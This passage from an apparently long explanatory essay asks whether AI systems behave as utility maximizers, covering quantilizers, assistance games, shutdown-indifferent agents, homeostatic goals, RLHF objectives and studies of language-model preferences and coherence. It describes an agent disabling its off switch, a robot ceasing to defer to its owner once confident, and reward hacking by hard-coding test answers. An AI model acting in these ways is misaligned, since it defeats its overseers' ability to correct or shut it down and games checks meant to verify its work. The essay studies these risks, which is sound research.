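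Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires three bad choices in a row, each with an ordinary probability of 0.01, so the ordinary chance of disaster is one in a million. Quantilizing each choice separately with q = 0.1 could raise the three probabilities to 0.1 and the chance of disaster to one in a thousand. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to whole policies in Markov decision processes. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

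### Assistance games

Stuart Russell kept maximization but changed the objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls the usual approach of giving a machine a fixed objective the "standard model" of AI. He thinks it is unworkable outside artificial settings such as chess, because people can seldom write down everything they want. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

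The mathematical version is an assistance game. A person and a robot share one payoff, which only the person knows. The robot starts with probabilities for what the payoff might be and revises them as it watches her. Suppose it is deciding whether to throw out a box of her old letters. It assigns probability 0.7 to her wanting the space, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to her, and 0.3 to her treasuring the letters, in which case losing them is worth −15.

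- If the robot throws them out at once, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0.
- If it announces its plan and lets her switch it off, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot does best by letting her control the switch, because her decision is evidence about what she wants. The argument is close to Good's proof that free information cannot lower expected utility. A robot with the fixed objective of tidying the house would gain nothing from her decision.

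This assumes that the owner knows what she wants. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not she would like the space. Letting her decide is then worth 7 − 11.5e, and the robot does better to ignore her if she is wrong more than 39 per cent of the time. That threshold falls as the robot learns, to about 1.5 per cent if it becomes 99 per cent sure that she would like the space. So a machine designed this way defers while it is uncertain, but it can stop deferring once it is confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

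Russell concedes that if the machine can learn nothing more about the objective, it simply averages over the possible objectives and acts like a machine with a fixed one. Here it would throw out the letters for an expected value of 2.5. His result that an uncertain machine is never worse than no machine also depends on assumptions about its starting probabilities. If it assigned zero probability to her treasuring the letters, it could never learn that she does.

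Several problems remain open. Russell asks how a machine should weigh different people's interests, including those of people with evil preferences, and how to keep it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He argues that the algorithms that select social media posts already do something similar by learning to make users' clicks more predictable.

### No preference about how long to run

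Elliott Thornley, who defended incomplete preferences in the dispute over coherence, proposes training an agent to have them. It would have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment of shutdown. It would still prefer the better of two trajectories of the same length.

Omohundro's chess robot is an example of how this could work. It wins 8 games a day and might be switched off after the first day, but it can spend that day disabling its switch instead of playing.

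| Action | Games won if it is off after day 1 | Games won if it runs for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Play as usual | 8 | 800 |
| Disable the switch | 0 | 792 |

A maximizer disables the switch because doing so makes the second column more likely. Suppose instead that an agent has no preference between the columns and compares its options only within each one. Playing as usual is better in both columns, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It doesn't maximize across runs of different lengths, but it still tries to win as many games as it can for as long as it runs. Indifference between the columns would not be enough, because an indifferent agent would prefer the longer run if that run offered one more win.

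The comparison has this result because the robot must give up some games to disable the switch. If it could block the switch without giving up any games, neither action would be better in either column, and its preferences would not rule out blocking it. The robot also would not give up a game to repair a broken switch. Training is difficult too, because an ordinary reward leaves no gaps in an agent's preferences, so the developers need a method that rewards good play without also rewarding longer runs.

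### Several setpoints at once

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, proposes agents with many needs, each with its own setpoint, as an animal needs both food and water. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* traces the proposal to his blog posts from 2017 and 2018.

Suppose an agent has 5 units too much food and 5 too little water. If its score were food plus water, the surplus would cancel the shortage. If the score is instead minus the sum of the squared gaps, it is −25 − 25 = −50, and more food makes it worse. The agent has to drink, and once both gaps are closed it has nothing further to gain. It is still a maximizer, but with a different objective, much like Keramati and Gutkin's thirsty animals. Extreme effort on one need will often upset another, which gives some protection against endless counting, but only for things that have a setpoint,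 and the neighbour's computers have none.

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, tested whether existing systems can handle such goals. An agent moves around a small map, five squares by five inside the walls, for 400 steps. In the simplest test more food is always better. In the homeostatic tests the agent loses points for having either too little or too much. He trained several kinds of reinforcement learner for about a million steps each and ran them on maps they had not seen. He also tried the language model GPT-4o-mini, though only once per test. The average scores include:

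| Test | Random moves | Best Q-learning agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a setpoint | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with setpoints | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Two agents sharing food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The Q-learning agents were nearly perfect at collecting food without limit, but with a setpoint they did about as well as an agent that moved at random. Even when the map never changed, the best learner scored only −72.91. The task was possible, since the hand-written rules could do it. But Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner did maintain a setpoint, so the problem may be how these agents were built and trained rather than homeostatic rewards themselves.

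However, in a test where food regrows more slowly when little is left, random moves scored 9.04 and the hand-written rules only 0.64. The random agent took so long to find the food that the food had already spread all over the map.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map and gave language models the numbers as text. They ran GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku ten times on each task, for 100 steps a run. When there was only one quantity to manage, both models largely kept it near its target. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often began well and then let one rise far above its target. In one run GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, then 25, and was consuming 325 by step 99. That resource finished 10,978 units above its target, although the model only had to consume nothing and wait. It kept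 the first resource within a few units of its target throughout.

In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two goods, and each extra unit of a good was worth less than the last. From step 11 of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first good. It ended with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other, when it could have had about 615 of each. Reminding the models to balance the goods improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

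Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures systematically resemble the behavior of runaway optimizers. They also suggest a more mundane explanation, which fits the first run at least as well. A model that predicts text may continue the pattern of its own recent answers, for example by answering 30 after 15, 20 and 25. The models didn't need their earlier answers to do the task, so hiding those answers would test this explanation. If the escalation stopped, the model had probably been copying itself rather than pursuing more of the resource. The paper presents selected runs without overall scores, and both models date from 2024, so it doesn't show how common the failures were or whether newer models share them.

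Pihlakas has also planned a test closer to Armstrong's worry. In it, an agent with setpoints will be able to create helpers that respect the setpoints or helpers that maximize without limit, and it will have to learn to create only the first kind.

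## Whether today's language models behave as maximizers, 2022–2026

The language models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests weren't built to manage resources. Developers first train a language model to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next word. They then train it further to give answers that people approve of, a method that spread quickly after OpenAI applied it to its models in 2022. This second stage maximizes a reward. But a procedure that maximizes can produce a machine that doesn't, just as Kalman's optimization produced an air conditioner that only multiplies a reading by one half. The training method therefore doesn't establish whether the model behaves as a maximizer.

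### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a score. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers to the same question and fit a reward r to their choices. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If three people in four prefer A, r(A) must exceed r(B) by ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the difference matters, so we can set r(B) to 0. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict the reward for answers that nobody has compared. The formula treats disagreements as random noise around a single scale of value, the assumption Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticized.

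Developers then adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

J = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Both sums run over the possible answers y to a question. π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives it. The first sum is the average reward. The second is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model becomes less like the original, and β sets the size of this penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people have judged, and may give high rewards to strange text.

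The best probabilities are proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and r(y) is the reward for that answer. Suppose the original model gives answer A with probability 0.2 and answer B with probability 0.8, and the rewards are 1.1 for A and 0 for B. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.2 × exp(1.1) ≈ 0.6 and B's is 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8, so the trained model should give A with probability 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43.

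| Probability of A | Average reward | Penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (original model) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.61 | −0.51 |

The model that does best by this standard still gives the worse answer more than half the time. Halving β raises the probability of A to 0.69, and that probability approaches 1 only as β approaches zero.

A maximizer with r as its utility function would always give A. But J is higher for a random mixture of the answers than for either answer with certainty. This ranking violates the independence axiom, as does Machina's mother's preference for tossing a coin. The model this training would ideally produce is more like Taylor's quantilizer, but a quantilizer limits how much more likely any plan can become, whereas a large enough reward in this training can make any rare answer nearly certain.

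For mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards based on checks a computer can run, such as whether a program passes its tests. Some developers drop the penalty for these tasks, and the best model under the training objective is then one that always gives an answer with the highest reward.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common utility maximization is in research on value alignment. They started from four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that deal centrally with value alignment. Two team members read each of these, and the team found that 87 per cent use utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly.

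The readers agreed on this item 84.2 per cent of the time, but two people who each answered yes for a random 87 per cent of the papers would agree about 77 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.365. The choice of starting papers also favours the result, since research that cites them is likely to use their methods. The result is good evidence about one large branch of alignment research but weaker evidence about the whole field.

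Smart and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that models trained this way behave according to utility theory. The two-answer example is a reason not to assume that they will.

### Measured utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 models, including GPT-4o. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, switching the order. They then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome:

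P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

The more capable the model, the better the formula predicted its choices. More capable models were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent.

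Mazeika and colleagues also measured the utilities that models assign to gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They inferred the distance between two utilities from how reliably a model picked one outcome over the other, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from gambles, so the two measures need not agree. Yet as models became more capable, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. The same was true of uncertain events, such as elections, for which the question gave no probabilities.

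Most of this evidence concerns models' stated preferences. When the questions were open-ended, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This was far more often than chance, but a strict maximizer would always do so. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Its developers presumably did not intend this. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing the reward model used in training with a model's own values.

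### Changing the question

A utility function that fits one list of questions may fail on slightly different ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, the versions might range from a country where the state censors every newspaper to one where reporters can publish anything. They compared every version in 100 of these sets with 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one when each is compared with the same unrelated outcome.

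On average, the 16 model configurations passed this test for 59.5 per cent of the comparisons. Some of the results were:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, greatly helped the GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 worse. The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the medium-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge as models become more capable.

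The test is strict because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A model with an independent one-in-twelve chance of slipping at each step would pass only 59 per cent of the time. The average result is so compatible with a utility function plus a modest amount of noise, which is what Mazeika and colleagues had fitted. But uniform noise would not explain why models without reasoning passed 68 per cent of comparisons about life and species and only 38 per cent of those about personal freedom. The test can also be too easy. A model that chose every rung equally often would pass, and the choices of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, changed little from rung to rung.

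Wording matters more in some moral dilemmas. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, on trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. Rewording the question changed the results by 69 to 100 percentage points. One rewording replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" A consistent person could answer these two questions differently, so not all of the change is incoherence. Still, a utility function fitted to one wording may be useless for predicting answers to another.

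### Choices that lead to work

Economists distrust preferences that people state without having to act on them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, begin the tasks they chose. One choice was between converting 80 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius and converting 160. Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Wang and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices, as developers do with people's choices, and found that cyclic preferences were rarer in more capable models.

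This supports Mazeika and colleagues and seems to conflict with the ladder results. The conflict may be partly because Wang and colleagues compared models that differed enormously in ability, while the clearest ladder comparison was within one model family. The two studies also measured different things. A model can rank a fixed set of tasks without cycles and still respond erratically when someone slightly improves one option.

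*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, would work harder for outcomes they prefer. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

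| Comparison | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. That alone would not rule out a maximizer, because an agent with no reason to save effort would do its best for any outcome it preferred to losing. But the appeals for effort improved the work, so the models had not been doing their best. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did not ignore the stakes altogether, because their work was worse when the cause was harmful. The simplest reading is that a model may rank an outcome highly in a questionnaire without working toward it elsewhere.

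### Gambles

Language models handle simple gambles more like textbook maximizers than most people do. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five of nine models, among them GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, accepted at least 94 per cent of gambles worth more on average than a sure amount and at most 10 per cent of those worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 83.5 per cent of the better gambles and 10.8 per cent of the worse ones. GPT-4o mini accepted more than half of the worse ones.

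When choosing between a gamble and a sure amount with the same average value, most models took the sure amount. Expected utility theory allows this, since each extra dollar may add less utility than the one before. But prospect theory best fitted the choices of eight of the nine models. This is some evidence that the models depart from expected utility in humanlike ways, though a theory with more adjustable parameters can also fit data more easily.

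These gambles did not include Allais's pair of choices, which test independence more directly. Even if a model made the choices Allais described, that alone would not show which axiom had failed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the same choices in 1986 without giving up independence, by supposing that the chooser cannot compare some of the options. A model's training data also presumably includes many discussions of the paradox, so the model might repeat a textbook answer instead of revealing a preference.

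In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o chose between investment portfolios and largely satisfied the axioms tested. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different condition from the one Allais attacked. It requires that adding a third option not change how someone chooses between the first two. If a model chooses shares over bonds, but bonds over shares when gold is also offered, no fixed utility for each portfolio can explain its choices.

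### Systematic and incoherent failure

A dangerous maximizer of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom described fails by pursuing the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail this way or simply make inconsistent mistakes. They used the statistical identity

error = bias² + variance

in which bias is the gap between the average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much results differ between attempts. They call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence. Suppose three programs should each set a room to 20 degrees:

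| Settings in four attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 21, 25, 21, 25 | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |

The first program looks as if it has a setpoint of 23. The second has no consistent wrong target.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they were equally or less consistent.

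Researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so in this setting they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging many answers reduced the variance, but an agent can't average over several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

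The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure ignores the size of the error. A program that alternates between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees when the target is 20 has an error-incoherence of 1, although it does its job almost perfectly. A superhuman machine could likewise score as highly incoherent and still get nearly everything it aimed for. The post also argues that bias in these tests may reflect a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. The paper's team replied that the word "coherence" had confused readers, that they had studied only whether errors agree across attempts, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence.

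The finding about long reasoning may not be due to the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long chains of reasoning can plausibly support more of the available answers than short ones. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question to control for difficulty, but this would not remove this effect.

This kind of coherence also doesn't distinguish maximizers from regulators. A reader of *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, the 2023 post behind the study, noticed that it places a thermostat among the most coherent systems. An earlier proposal, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), addresses goals more directly. It compares the probability of getting a policy by computing one that does well on a random reward function with the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random.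 In small decision problems, the policies it rated as goal-directed reached more states and were less likely to stay where they were, much as in Turner's theorems. However, the paper's experiment with LLaMA-2-7B tested only whether a classifier could detect which kind of training signal a model had received.

### Pursuing the score

Inconsistent errors are little reassurance if developers reward the wrong thing. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list, but its reward depends only on three test lists. The model can get full marks by writing a program that stores the three correct answers and can't sort anything else. Developers call this reward hacking. A model that did it every time would make consistent errors, with high bias and no variance.

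Hägele and colleagues think the training objectives in their own tasks were not seriously misspecified. When an objective is badly specified, they expect more capable models to follow it more closely and consistently, until most of the remaining error is the gap between the objective and what the developers wanted. In a February 2026 summary on Anthropic's website, they acknowledge that consistent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem, and they want more research on reward hacking.

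A model that hacks its tests may be planning to get a high score, or it may have picked up a habit that training happened to reward. An experimenter could distinguish the two by telling the model that its score now depends on something else, such as a reviewer's opinion of the code. A model pursuing the score should then try to impress the reviewer, while one acting from habit might go on storing test answers.

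The same ambiguity affects preferences that appear unrelated to any score. Wang and colleagues regard several of their models' preferences as unexplained by training, and point out that training often rewards models for doing tedious work. But a long list of conversions offers more chances to make a mistake than a short one, and a metaphor has no single correct answer, so a score-seeking model might also avoid the long list. It might also avoid questions with unwelcome answers if the people who rated its answers during training had given bad news lower scores.
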